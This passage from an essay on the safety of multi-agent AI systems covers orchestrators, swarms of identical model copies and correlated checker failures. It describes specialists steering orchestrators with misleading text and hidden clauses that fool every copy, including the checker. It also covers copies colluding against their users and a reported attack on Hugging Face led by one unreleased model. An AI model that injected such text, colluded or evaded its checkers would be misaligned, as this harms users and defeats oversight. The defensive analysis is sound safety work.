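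Part of this argument is weaker a year later. A single strong agent can now do every step in the financial example, so the network is less necessary for general ability than it seemed. The argument from cost and the concern about control still hold. If twelve companies own the agents in a network, no company can read all the messages, test the whole system or replace a faulty part that belongs to someone else. Such a network has few of the safety benefits that Drexler expected from separate parts.

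It may also be hard to notice when such a network has become dangerous, because no single model will fail a safety test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They also propose keeping markets of AI agents separate from the open internet and real financial systems, and having people verify outputs before they take effect. Human verification would face the commercial pressure that Gwern describes.

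### Small models that direct larger ones

The overseer might not have to be the most intelligent part of the system. In *ToolOrchestra* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA trained a model with only eight billion parameters to direct other models, some of them more intelligent than itself. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on whole sequences of reasoning and tool calls. The small model is given each tool's name, description and list of inputs in the same format, whether the tool is a simple program or a large language model.

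If this approach works for harder jobs, a developer can let a modestly skilled orchestrator control the tools while giving stronger models little access. This would ease Ngo's concern about a brilliant overseer, although he had in mind plans much longer and broader than a single question or task.

A weak orchestrator is also easier to fool. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested a model of about this size, and it nearly always proposed what the attacker wanted. A stronger specialist might be able to steer the orchestrator by returning misleading text, and so use the orchestrator's access. Developers should therefore limit the orchestrator as tightly as if it were the strongest model in the system.

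The descriptions are another weak point. To describe a language model, the researchers have it attempt ten training tasks, and another model writes a description from the results. This is a sensible way to summarize what a model is good at, but it is not a safety test. If a model does something harmful in one task out of a hundred, there is about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that it won't happen in any of the ten.

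### Teams of identical specialists

Many systems that appear to have specialists actually use one general model several times. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a feature of Anthropic's coding agent that lets a lead agent delegate to teammates, which research, debug and build in parallel. Each teammate has its own role, but all of them can be copies of the same model. Such copies differ in their instructions and in what they have read, but they have the same weights, and so the same skills and weaknesses.

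This is a problem for any design in which the parts check each other. Suppose a checker misses 10% of faults. If three checkers make their mistakes independently, all three miss the same fault only 0.1% of the time (0.1³). But if half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot in weights they all share, every copy misses the same 5% of faults. The three copies together then miss just over 5%, about fifty times as many as independent checkers would, and adding more copies can't bring the rate below 5%.

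An attacker can also exploit the similarity between copies of the same model. A hidden clause that reliably fools one copy will probably fool any others that read it, including the copy assigned to look for hidden clauses.

Identical copies may also find it easier to cooperate against their user. Drexler lists similarity among the conditions that help systems collude. Tomašev and colleagues mention it as an advantage, because copies are less likely to work against one another. Both are right, since similarity helps copies agree on bad plans as well as good ones.

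The attack on Hugging Face suggests that having many agents is not enough to prevent this. Most of the activity came from one unreleased model. Hundreds of the agents on the message board never joined the attack, but it went ahead without them because, in Drexler's terms, it didn't depend on everyone taking part. An agent that declines to join in gives a system little protection unless it can also stop the others or alert someone who can.

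Drexler argued in his retrospective that developers can make copies of a model more diverse through fine-tuning, further training and different instructions. This probably helps, but giving a copy a different role in its instructions may not remove a flaw in the weights. Keeping information from a copy is more dependable. A copy that has never seen the contract can't obey its hidden clause, so it can judge a proposed email without that influence, even though it has the same weights as the agent that wrote the email.

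The table shows which benefits survive when the parts are copies. The verdicts are inferences from how each benefit works.

| Benefit | Copies of one model | Separately trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Less authority for each part | Yes, with separate grants | Yes, with separate grants |
| Less information for each part | Yes, with separate contexts | Yes, with separate contexts |
| Less ability in each part | No | Only if the models are really narrow |
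| Independent checks | Weak | Better, if their training differs |
| Replacing a faulty part | Not if the fault is in the weights | Yes, if a substitute exists |

A firm that wants independent checks should therefore use a checker from a different model family. The two models may still share some blind spots, because they may have learned from much of the same public text or one may have trained on the other's answers. The firm can measure this by planting 1,000 known faults and counting how many each model misses and how many both miss. If each misses 100 and their mistakes are independent, both should miss about 10 of the same faults. With a shared blind spot like the one in the example above, both would miss about 53, and the second model would catch only about half of the faults the first missed, instead of 90%.
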